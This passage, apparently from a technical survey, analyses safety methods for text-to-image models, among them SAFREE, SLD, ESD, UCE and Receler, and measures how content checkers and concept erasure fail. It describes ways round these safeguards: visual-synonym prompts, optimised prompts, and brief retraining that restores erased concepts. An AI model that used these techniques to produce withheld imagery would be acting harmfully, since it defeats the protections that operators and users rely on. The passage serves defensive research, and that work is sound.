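The first term falls as the unsafe description moves towards the safe one's original position. The second term keeps the safe description near that position, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. If the unsafe and safe embeddings start with a similarity of 0.6 and $\lambda=1$, the initial loss is 0.4, all from the first term. If training raises that similarity to 0.9 but lets the safe description drift to a similarity of 0.95 with its original position, the loss is $0.1+0.05=0.15$. The unsafe descriptions specify the exposed concept, and the encoder has to generalise from them to prompts they don't include.

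AdvUnlearn tries to make that generalisation more reliable with adversarial training. Each round has two parts. First, an optimiser looks for a change to the target prompt that would bring the erased concept back. Then the training updates the text encoder so that even the changed prompt no longer does so. Written as a formula, the builder solves

$$\min_{E'}\;\mathcal L_{\text{erase}}(E',c^{*})+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(E')$$

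where $c^{*}$ is the changed prompt from the first part. To protect ordinary prompts, $\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}$ compares the noise predictions before and after the change, as in the formula that Xie and colleagues quote. The search for $c^{*}$ makes the defence reach more than the word "nudity" itself. But it starts from that word and succeeds when it finds a route back to the same concept, so it mostly explores the surroundings of the anchor.

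According to Huang and colleagues, text encoder alignment may fail on visual synonyms because their embeddings contain nothing explicitly harmful to redirect. Training the encoder to redirect a broad range of terms also makes it represent ordinary language less accurately. Both objections are plausible given how the training works, and a later section compares measurements on visual synonyms. Newer models also have more than one text encoder, so retraining CLIP alone would leave FLUX.1's T5 encoder unchanged.

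### SAFREE: projecting tokens away from a list of keywords

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) alters embeddings without retraining anything. The developer writes a short list of keywords for the unsafe concept, such as "Pornography" for nudity. The text encoder turns each keyword into a vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix $C$. *SAFREE* treats the subspace of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding these columns as the unsafe region. With one keyword, this subspace is a line through the origin, and with two it is normally a plane.

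The matrix

$$P_C=C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

projects any vector onto this subspace, which means that it returns the closest point there. Subtracting that point leaves the part at right angles to every keyword. SAFREE replaces the embedding $p$ of a suspicious token with

$$p_{\text{proj}}=P_{\text{in}}\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. $P_{\text{in}}$ is a second projection, built from the user's own prompt in the same way as $P_C$. It keeps the result among vectors that resemble the prompt, so that the denoiser doesn't receive something unlike any text.

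To find suspicious tokens, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the remaining embeddings and measures how far the average is from the subspace. If leaving out a token increases this distance, that token had brought the average closer to the subspace. SAFREE marks a token when the distance measured without it is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens.

In a two-dimensional example, a single keyword has the embedding $c=(3,4)$ and a prompt has three tokens with embeddings $(5,5)$, $(5,0)$ and $(6,3)$. Without the first token, the average of the others is $(5.5,1.5)$, which is 3.5 from the line through the origin and $c$. Without the second, the distance is 2, and without the third it is 2.5. SAFREE marks the first token because 3.5 is more than 1% above 2.25, the mean of the other two distances. The same test does not mark either of the other tokens.

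The projection matrix for one keyword is

$$P_C=\frac{cc^{\top}}{c^{\top}c}=\frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix}9&12\\12&16\end{pmatrix}$$

Applied to $(5,5)$, it gives $(4.2,5.6)$, and subtracting this leaves $(0.8,-0.6)$. The result is at right angles to the keyword because $3\times0.8-4\times0.6=0$. $P_{\text{in}}$ has no effect here because the averages already span the whole plane. The token's cosine similarity with the keyword falls from 0.99 to 0, and the other two tokens do not change.

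The example also makes a weakness visible. The test is relative, so the token nearest to the keywords can be marked even in a prompt that is nowhere near them, and a margin of 1% is small. SAFREE probably alters tokens in many harmless prompts. Yoon and colleagues limit the damage by applying the new embeddings for only some of the denoising steps, and they set the number by the formula

$$t'=\gamma\cdot\text{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

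The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With the paper's setting of $\gamma=10$, a token that the projection hardly changes gives 5 steps, and one that ends up at right angles to its original direction gives about 7, so the rule as printed adapts only within a fairly narrow range. A final component weakens coarse features of the image being generated where the altered prompt makes them stronger than the original prompt would.

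On I2P prompts for nudity, SAFREE lowered the unsafe-image rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.178 to 0.034. (The starting rate is far below the 0.45 that Huang and colleagues measured, so the two sets of results shouldn't be mixed.) On four collections of prompts that other researchers had built to defeat safeguards, the rates were between 0.697 and 0.987 without SAFREE and between 0.114 and 0.585 with it. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.3 to 31.1. MACE, a method that retrains the denoiser, reached a lower unsafe-image rate on I2P, 0.023, but its CLIP score dropped to 29.4.

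SAFREE works with other architectures because it only needs access to the embeddings and the forming latent. With Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, the rate on one of the four collections fell from 0.715 to 0.271. Yoon and colleagues also tried it on video, with GPT-4o as the judge. For the video model CogVideoX, it reduced unsafe sexual videos from 76% to 30%, but violent ones only from 80% to 59%. A few keywords may describe nudity fairly well and violence poorly, which would explain the difference, but the test had only 296 prompts across five categories and doesn't establish the reason.

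Yoon and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that SAFREE has limitations when toxic prompts become "much more implicit". This is because the projection removes almost nothing from a token whose embedding points in a direction unrelated to the keywords, whatever picture the token produces. Adding keywords enlarges the subspace, and a later section covers how this can worsen results for harmless prompts.

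### Layers in a deployed service

Companies combine several filters and publish little about them. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appeared to use word lists, while OpenAI's DALL·E 3 combined word lists with a language model that processed the prompt and a classifier for the finished picture. OpenAI also used several layers for the image generator it built into ChatGPT in March 2025. The chat model can refuse a request, classifiers can block the prompt, and the resulting image is checked by further classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's written content policies, which specify the unsafe concepts.

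Layers help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose a prompt filter misses 20% of the requests that would give an unsafe picture and an image checker misses 30%. If the misses are independent, $0.2\times0.3=6\%$ of the unsafe pictures reach a user. If every request that gets past the prompt filter also gets past the checker, 20% do. The prompt filter might miss nearly all implicit prompts, and then about 30% of the unsafe pictures they produce would reach a user, because only the checker would be stopping them.

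Errors on harmless requests add up across layers. If the prompt filter wrongly refuses 3% of these requests and the image checker wrongly withholds 5% of the remaining pictures, almost 8% of harmless requests fail. An operator who adds a layer therefore often has to make each layer less strict.

### Checking the picture without reading the prompt

The checker that examines the finished image is the most important layer for the argument about exposed concepts. Huang and colleagues object that safeguards miss prompts that name nothing unsafe, but this checker receives only pixels. If "spilled red paint" and an explicit request for blood produce the same picture, it gives both the same score. Its builder doesn't have to foresee the practically unlimited ways to phrase a request, and the kinds of picture a service wants to withhold fit on a short list.

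This is a good defence of filtering, and it answers the part of the objection that concerns wording. But the checker still depends on the categories it was trained to detect, the pictures that represented them in training and the score at which it intervenes. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) contains the best recent measurements of these dependencies.

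A language model turned captions of news photographs into openly harmful prompts in five categories. Five models that anyone can download, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, generated pictures from these prompts with all external filters switched off. Eight people rated 1,500 of the pictures on a scale of none, mild, moderate and extreme, with at least four ratings per picture. Ratings of mild or above counted as unsafe.

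The raters found violence in 89.2% of the pictures from gore prompts and sexual content in 47.6% of those from sexual prompts. They found the intended harm in 46.0% of the pictures for hate speech, 43.6% for stereotypes and 34.5% for self-harm. Unaltered captions gave safe pictures at least 96% of the time in every category. The prompts were explicit, so these rates don't measure how models respond to implicit ones. This hardly matters for testing image checkers, because they never receive the prompt.

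Giakoumoglou and colleagues then ran three commercial or openly available checkers on the rated pictures: OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pictures that the human raters considered unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe pictures that the checker flagged. All figures use a threshold of 0.5.

| Precision / recall | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
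|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% | 10.0% / 20.1% |
| Violence | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 59.3% / 37.2% |
| Self-harm | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% | 9.4% / 58.5% |
| Hate speech | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100% / 6.8% | 22.4% / 56.0% |
| Stereotypes | 5.2% / 8.2% | 0% / 0% | 9.9% / 31.7% |

The checkers fail on stereotypes because of what they were built to detect. OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no category for stereotypes or hate speech in pictures, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used the highest score from any category the tools did have. On stereotypes, all three checkers had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.49, no better than chance. An operator can't fix that by moving the threshold, because the scores contain no useful information about this harm. The missing stereotype category is the same kind of gap as the missing violence category in 2022.

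Low recall for sexual content and self-harm has a different cause, at least for OpenAI's tool, which is the 0.5 threshold. The tool flagged only 14.9% of the self-harm pictures, but its AUC was 0.95, so it nearly always scored them higher than the others, though usually not above 0.5. For sexual content the AUC was 0.92. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the limitations persist at every threshold. Their figures support this for stereotypes, but a lower threshold would clearly help OpenAI's tool catch more sexual content, violence and self-harm, with more false alarms.

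Counting mild pictures as unsafe also lowers measured recall. About 183 of the 1,500 pictures had some sexual content, and raters called roughly 56 of these mild. OpenAI's tool flagged about 56 of the 183. Even if all the flagged pictures were moderate or extreme, the tool would have caught only about 44% of the pictures in those two categories. The strict human standard therefore explains part of the low recall, but not most of it.

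How well a checker detects sexual content also seems to depend on which model generated the picture. Human raters found sexual content in 66% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures from sexual prompts, while OpenAI's tool flagged 10.4% of such pictures in the study's full collection. For AbsoluteReality, a community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the raters found sexual content in 54% and the tool flagged 45.8%. The exact numbers are uncertain because the raters judged only 50 pictures per model, and FLUX.1-dev's pictures may have been milder. Still, a gap this large suggests that an operator should retest a checker whenever the generator changes. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that the checkers do worse on synthetic pictures because they were trained mainly on real photographs.

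Programs that detect whether a picture is AI-generated showed a similar dependence on training data. One such program, SPAI, was trained on pictures of everyday scenes. It gave safe synthetic pictures an average score of 87.6% and extreme ones only 79.9%. A version trained further on social media pictures, including explicit material, gave the safe pictures 81.4% and the extreme ones 97.3%. The more varied training pictures largely removed the weakness, which is encouraging for image checkers too, although builders can't collect examples of every harm.

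Lowering the threshold is less attractive in an ordinary service than in this test, because most pictures in an ordinary service are harmless. Judging from its figures for sexual content, Rekognition wrongly flagged about 71 of the 1,317 non-sexual pictures, or 5.4%. Suppose 1,000 of a million pictures were sexual. At the same rates, Rekognition would catch about 707 of them and wrongly flag more than 53,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The error rate on everyday pictures may be much lower, since many of the 1,317 showed gore or other disturbing things. But the calculation helps explain why a company might choose a high threshold like OpenAI's and accept that it misses a lot of unsafe content.

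An image checker also can't use the prompt to interpret an ambiguous picture. If someone asks for spilled red paint and gets something that looks like blood, the checker may withhold what the user wanted. When it flags a picture, the operator can only refuse the result or try again. Its biggest weakness is that people who run an open model on their own computers can leave it out, which is a large part of why researchers have tried to change the model itself.

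## Editing a concept out of the model

Training a new model on filtered pictures takes a lot of computing time and doesn't fully prevent explicit output. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit pictures out of the training data and used 150,000 GPU-hours on the project. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) used version 2.0 to generate pictures from the I2P prompts. A nudity detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of them, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

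Concept editing, also known as concept erasure, is a cheaper alternative. It changes the weights of a finished model, or the steps by which the model generates, so that an anchor such as "nudity" no longer leads to the unsafe picture. (Papers in this field often use "anchor" for the harmless concept that takes the unsafe one's place. "Replacement" is a clearer name for that.)

### Safe Latent Diffusion: steering away from a list of words

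Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights alone and changes the guidance formula. To the two noise predictions that guidance already uses, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third for a fixed phrase $c_S$ that describes what to avoid:

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\gamma\big]$$

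$$\gamma=\mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The safety term $\gamma$ points from the empty prompt towards the unsafe phrase, and the formula subtracts it. The factor $\mu$ sets its strength separately for each entry of the latent:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min(1,\,s_S|d|)&\text{if }d<\lambda\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad d=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_S)$$

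Here $s_S$ is a scale and $\lambda$ a threshold, both of which the operator chooses. (Schramowski and colleagues print a maximum instead of the minimum, but their text describes a cap at 1.)

In the earlier guidance example, the predictions were 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for the user's prompt, which gave 1.1 at $s=3$. Suppose the prediction for the unsafe phrase is 0.6. In SLD, $d=-0.1$ is below the threshold, and a large scale brings $\mu$ to 1. The safety term is then 0.4, and the result is $0.2+3\times(0.3-0.4)=-0.1$. If the prediction for the unsafe phrase were 0.1 instead, $d$ would be 0.4, above the threshold, and SLD would leave the 1.1 unchanged.

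The unsafe phrase is a list of 20 terms. Eight concern violence and injury: violence, brutality, cruelty, harm, suffering, suicide, weapons and blood. Three concern sex and the body: sexual, nudity and bodily fluids. The rest are theft, vandalism, drug use, child abuse, illegal activity, humiliation, harassment, hate and obscene gestures. An operator can change the exposed concepts by editing the list.

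At every step, SLD's denoiser predicts the noise for the anchor phrase from the partly denoised latent $z_t$, so the safety term depends partly on the emerging image. SLD doesn't search the user's prompt for the anchor words, and it can suppress blood that the prompt never mentions, as long as the denoiser connects the word "blood" with the shapes and colours that are forming.

SLD has four settings. The weakest waits 15 steps before intervening, which preserves the composition, and it usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. The strongest acts from the first step. On I2P, the share of pictures that two detectors flagged fell from 39% without SLD to 29% with the weakest setting and 9% with the strongest. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the detectors' false-alarm rate is also about 9%, so few of the pictures still flagged at the strongest setting may have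 been unsafe. Negative prompting, a common technique that replaces the empty prompt with the unsafe phrase, reduced the share to 18%.

SLD has the same practical weakness as a checker for finished pictures, since anyone who runs the model can leave the extra term out.

### Erased Stable Diffusion: training the model on its own predictions

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) builds a similar subtraction into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wanted an edited model, with weights $\theta$, that makes a picture $x$ less likely the better it fits the unsafe description $c$:

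$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The weights $\theta^*$ belong to a frozen copy of the original model, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the original model is equally likely to generate two pictures, but the description fits the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. With $\eta=1$, the edited model is eight times as likely to generate the second picture as the first.

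Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for a large model. But Bayes' rule relates $P(c\mid x)$ to the ratio of $P(x\mid c)$ and $P(x)$, and noise predictions can stand in for the slopes of the logarithms of those probabilities. This leads to a loss that contains only noise predictions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\underbrace{c}_{\text{anchor}})-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

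$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\underbrace{c}_{\text{anchor}})-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

If the original model predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for the anchor, and $\eta=1$, the target is $0.2-(0.5-0.2)=-0.1$. Training on this target teaches the edited model to shift its prediction for the anchor as far away from the concept as the original model shifted it towards the concept.

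The anchor has a third role that the formula doesn't show. It is the prompt from which the edited model generates the partly denoised latents $z_t$ used in training. Training takes 1,000 updates and uses no example images and no text other than the anchor and the empty prompt.

The effect depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where text enters the denoiser, and ESD-u changes all the other layers. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word, while self-attention contributed to the car in both pictures. They therefore recommend ESD-x for an artist's name and ESD-u for nudity, which must be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

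One of the first editing methods was already designed to address the fact that a prompt without unsafe words can produce an unsafe picture. It edits layers that don't read the prompt directly. But the training still corrects those layers only for the anchor, and the loss doesn't guarantee that the change carries over to a prompt for red paint.

Researchers still use ESD as a baseline, for example in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), but papers disagree about whether it applies to newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls it fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because that model uses a different noise schedule. However, *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a method that applies an adapted ESD loss to the velocity predictions of rectified flow models. It also describes DVE, another method for these models, which finds the difference between the velocities for an unsafe concept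 and for a replacement. Both methods still require someone to name the unsafe concept.

### Unified Concept Editing: solving for new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method that requires no training. UCE changes only the matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values for cross-attention, and it calculates their new entries directly in less than a minute.

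Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices. The builder chooses a set $E$ of embeddings to edit and a set $P$ to preserve. Every anchor $c_i$ in $E$ gets a new output $v_i^*$. For an artist's name, this can be the old output for "art", and for nudity it is the old output for the empty prompt. The new matrix $W$ should minimise

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

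The first sum is small when the anchors lead to their new outputs, and the second when the preserved concepts keep their old ones. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives a linear equation with the solution

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The second bracket can be inverted only if the chosen embeddings span the embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes an extra term that guarantees the inverse exists and also helps preserve other concepts.

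Two dimensions are enough to see how far such an edit reaches. Let the old matrix be the identity, which leaves every embedding unchanged. The anchor is $(1,0)$, its new output is $(0,1)$, and the embedding to preserve is also $(0,1)$. The second bracket is then the identity too, and the solution is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

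A prompt at $(0.2,0.98)$ has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the anchor. The new matrix sends it to $(0,1.18)$, a shift of $(-0.2,+0.2)$, which is one fifth of the anchor's shift of $(-1,+1)$. The edit does not move a prompt at right angles to the anchor.

This doesn't mean that four fifths of the unsafe content survives, because the first row of $W$ is zero and no prompt can produce anything in the first coordinate. If the model could draw blood only from that coordinate, the edit would work for every prompt. A prompt for red paint gets past the edit only if later layers can draw something that looks like blood from the second coordinate, which the builder chose to preserve. How weak the edit is therefore depends on both the angle between the prompt and the anchor and what the rest of the denoiser does with the output.

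The toy case leaves out the nonlinearity of a real denoiser, which passes the keys through a softmax, combines many layers and repeats the whole calculation at every step. It also leaves out guidance, which exaggerates the differences between prompts. In a real model, a fifth of the edit could change the picture completely or have no visible effect.

The example also conveniently preserves an embedding at right angles to the anchor. If the builder preserves $(0.6,0.8)$ instead, the solution has the rows $(0,0.75)$ and $(1,0.25)$. It then sends $(0,1)$ to $(0.75,0.25)$, a large change to an embedding with no similarity to the anchor.

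According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections. UCE is harder to apply to FLUX.1's joint attention, because the anchor has no single fixed embedding there for its formula to use.

### Receler: training against rephrased prompts

A text encoder places "jeep" near "car", but an edit that removes "car" may be too weak to remove jeeps. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for removing one specified concept without considering related ones. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tried to extend an edit's reach by training it against changed prompts.

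Receler keeps the original weights and adds a small network, the eraser, after each cross-attention layer. Together, the erasers have only 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. Training uses the ESD loss with two additions. The first is a mask that marks the image regions where the anchor's tokens receive a lot of attention. Training penalises any eraser output outside the mask, so that removing a car doesn't alter the street behind it.

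Receler's second addition is adversarial training, which alternates between improving the erasers and learning extra prompt vectors that counteract them. The vectors succeed when the protected model, given the anchor and the vectors, predicts the same noise as the original model given the anchor alone. The erasers then have to suppress the concept even when the prompt includes these vectors.

Huang, Chang and colleagues tested the result on ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, frogs and lorries. They made a separate edited model for each and used ChatGPT to write 50 paraphrases per object, many of which didn't contain its name. They then checked the pictures with an object detector.

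| Object found in pictures (%) | Prompt names the erased object | Prompt paraphrases it | Other objects, which should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.1 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| ESD | 17.1 | 39.9 | 75.9 |
| UCE | 17.1 | 42.4 | 81.6 |
| Receler | 14.9 | 17.6 | 82.1 |

ESD and UCE failed to remove an object more than twice as often when the prompt paraphrased it as when the prompt named it, even though the original model drew the object slightly less often from paraphrases. Receler showed almost no difference between the two kinds of prompt, though cars still appeared in 62% of its pictures from paraphrases. Without the adversarial part, Receler's average failure rate on paraphrases rose from 17.6% to 26.3%.

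This is good evidence that an edit can reach well beyond its anchor. But like the synonyms in Latent Guard's test, these paraphrases still describe the unwanted thing itself, whereas a visual synonym describes something harmless that looks similar. Receler's adversarial search, like AdvUnlearn's, also starts from the anchor, so it may never get near such descriptions.

The measured reductions were also larger for nudity than for violence. On I2P, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell by 84.5% with Receler, 81.3% with ESD and 75.9% with UCE. The share of unsafe pictures from the violence prompts fell only from 46.3% to 27.1% with Receler and to about 35% with the other two. When Huang, Chang and colleagues tested Receler with prompts optimised to bring back erased concepts, it failed on 1.1% of the nudity prompts and 59.2% of the violence prompts. The nudity and violence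 tests used different detectors, which may explain part of the gap, but SAFREE's results on video showed a similar gap.

### Two methods from 2026

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) introduces HiRM, a method that edits the CLIP text encoder instead of the denoiser. HiRM falls between concept editing and the encoder retraining used in Safe-CLIP. It builds on earlier work that traced visual attributes such as style to the encoder's first block. Other work had found that complete meanings form only in the last block.

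HiRM therefore changes the weights of the first block but measures the result at the last:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\lVert h_k-a\,r_k\rVert^2$$

Here $h_k$ is the last block's output for token $k$ of a prompt that contains the anchor, $r_k$ is the vector that should replace it, and $a$ sets the strength. One version uses random directions for $r_k$, and another uses a replacement term, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh".

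Nudity has no obvious replacement, so Lee and colleagues take the difference between the representations of paired prompts with and without nudity, and subtract it from the representation of a nudity prompt. The pairs define the concept, so the direction they give can only be as general as they are.

A preliminary test shows why Lee and colleagues edit the model in one place and compute the loss in another. An older method, which edits one matrix in the first block, reduced nudity on a subset of I2P from 24.8% to 7.1%. Steering the first block's output towards random directions reduced it to 0.75%, but the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. The first block apparently represents features that many concepts share. They suggest that nudity is especially difficult because it emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of exposed skin.

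The HiRM paper also reports that the edited encoder works in FLUX.1 without further training. However, HiRM doesn't change FLUX.1's T5 encoder, so much of the prompt's meaning still reaches the transformer unedited.

*SafeRoPE* (2026) is a method for rectified flow transformers such as FLUX.1. These models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. SafeRoPE adds a further rotation to suppress unsafe content.

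SafeRoPE first collects queries and keys from unsafe examples in the attention heads that matter most for safety. For each head, a singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of these vectors, and those directions span an unsafe subspace. During generation, SafeRoPE projects each query or key onto the subspace and uses the size of the projection as a risk score. It then applies a learned rotation within the subspace to vectors that align strongly with unsafe content, which changes the attention scores computed from them. Vectors at right angles to the subspace are unchanged.

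This rotation is gentler than deleting the subspace, as SAFREE does with embeddings, because it preserves the vector's length. It also varies with the input, whereas UCE applies the same matrix to every prompt. The anchor is now a collection of examples inside the model. In joint attention, picture tokens also have queries and keys, so such a score could respond to the forming picture as well as to the words. For a visual synonym, it would respond to the picture only if the picture activates the directions found from openly unsafe examples.

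### Removing knowledge or blocking a route

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues claimed that ESD removes concepts permanently and that users can't circumvent it even if they have the weights. When an edited model produces a harmless picture from an unsafe prompt, it may have lost the ability to draw the concept, or it may still have the ability but the anchor no longer triggers it.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first case destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. They used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested for remaining traces in several ways. In one test, an optimiser searched for input embeddings that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the image.

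| Erased concept recognised (%) | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

On ordinary prompts, all five methods look successful. The other columns show that UCE and ESD-x mostly block one way of reaching the concept while leaving it in the model. ESD-u, which edits the layers that don't read the prompt directly, holds up better but far from completely. STEREO searches for prompts that defeat the edit and then trains against them, much as Receler does. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to draw the concept badly, left the fewest traces of it, but the edited models drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2% of the time, compared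 with 75.0% for UCE.

Some of the other tests are less informative. In one, the edited model filled in a missing part of a picture of the erased concept. The classifier still recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every method, but it was given the whole picture, including the original part. Another test made generation more random and recovered the concept in 22% to 31% of cases for UCE and the two versions of ESD, but Lu and colleagues made several attempts and kept the picture closest to the concept, which makes recovery more likely.

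Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, asked how easily a little retraining restores an erased concept. They edited ten objects and five art styles out of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE. They then retrained the edited models briefly, either with example pictures of the concept or with a reversed form of the ESD loss. An image classifier recognised the objects at these average rates:

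| | Before editing | After editing | Retrained with reversed loss | Retrained with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Liu and Zhang's text gives 59.03% for UCE under the reversed loss, but their results for the ten objects average 48.8%. They conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. This is a strong practical finding because someone who has the weights can undo the edit within minutes, which contradicts the claim that it is permanent.

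The experiment is weaker evidence about what the edited model still contained. Example pictures can teach a model something it has never seen, and the experiment had no comparison with a model that had never learned the concept. The reversed loss also needs a noise prediction for the erased concept as its target. In Liu and Zhang's notation, this prediction seems to come from the model before editing, although they attribute the recovery to signals inside the edited model. If the original model supplied the target, it may simply have taught the edited model the concept again.

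Lu and colleagues' test of whether edited models would finish partly formed pictures is more relevant to visual synonyms, because it involved no retraining. Once a picture of the concept had started to form, models edited with UCE or ESD often completed it. A harmless description might start a similar picture without passing through the anchor. The test doesn't establish that this happens, because the original model produced the early steps. Lu and colleagues also studied objects and styles, and explicitly excluded abstract concepts such as violence.

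Even completely removing a concept might not stop a model from producing visual synonyms for it. A model that had never learned what blood is could still draw spilled red paint from what it had learned about paint, liquids and the colour red, and a viewer could mistake the result for blood. To prevent this by editing, a builder would also have to remove some of that harmless knowledge.

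## Finding and disabling the parts that carry a concept

Concept editing often blocks one route to a concept but leaves the concept in the model. If a builder could find the parts of the network that depict blood and switch them off, the model should stop depicting blood under any prompt, even one that describes it as spilled red paint. Finding those parts is called localisation, and disabling them is called structural pruning.

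The search relies on the contrast described earlier, between prompts that contain the concept and similar prompts that don't. The simplest score for a component is the difference in its average activity:

$$s_i=\bar a_i(P^{+})-\bar a_i(P^{-})$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the average activity of component $i$, $P^{+}$ is the set of prompts with the concept, and $P^{-}$ is the set of prompts without it. Other scores estimate how much the output would change if component $i$ were missing. The builder then picks a cut-off and suppresses every component that scores above it.

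### Causal tracing and Diff-QuickFix

Causal tracing measures each layer's influence on the image by corrupting a word's embedding and then restoring one layer at a time. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from research on language models. The method runs the model three times on a caption such as "a bicycle in the style of Monet". The first run is normal. In the second, random noise corrupts the embedding of "Monet", and the picture loses the style. In the third, the embedding is still corrupted, but the researchers copy in one layer's activations from the first run at every denoising step. If the style comes back, that layer carries it.

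A layer's effect is the CLIP score of the third run minus that of the second, both measured against the original caption. If the corrupted picture scores 0.18 and repairing a layer raises the score to 0.28, that layer has an effect of 0.10. A layer whose repair raises the score only to 0.19 has almost no effect.

Basu and colleagues traced objects, style, colour and action through the 70 layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net and the 12 blocks of its text encoder. In the U-Net, the important layers were scattered and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer mattered only for style, and a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered only for action. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer mattered, and only at the last token of the subject.

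In another test, they added noise to the embedding of the entire caption, then restored the activations of certain U-Net layers to their values from a run with the intact caption. The picture still came out close to the original, so the right activations inside the denoiser can produce a picture even when the text embedding is unusable. But those activations came from the intact caption, so the test doesn't show whether a differently worded prompt, such as one that names nothing unsafe, would ever produce them.

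Because the text encoder had only one important place, Basu and colleagues built an edit for it, Diff-QuickFix, which changes the output matrix of that first self-attention layer. The builder supplies pairs of captions, one with the concept to remove and one with its replacement. For each pair, $k_i$ is the vector that reaches the matrix from the first caption, and $v_i$ is the original matrix's output for the second. The new matrix $W$ minimises

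$$\sum_{i}\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert^2$$

where $W'$ is the original matrix. As with UCE, a formula gives the answer directly:

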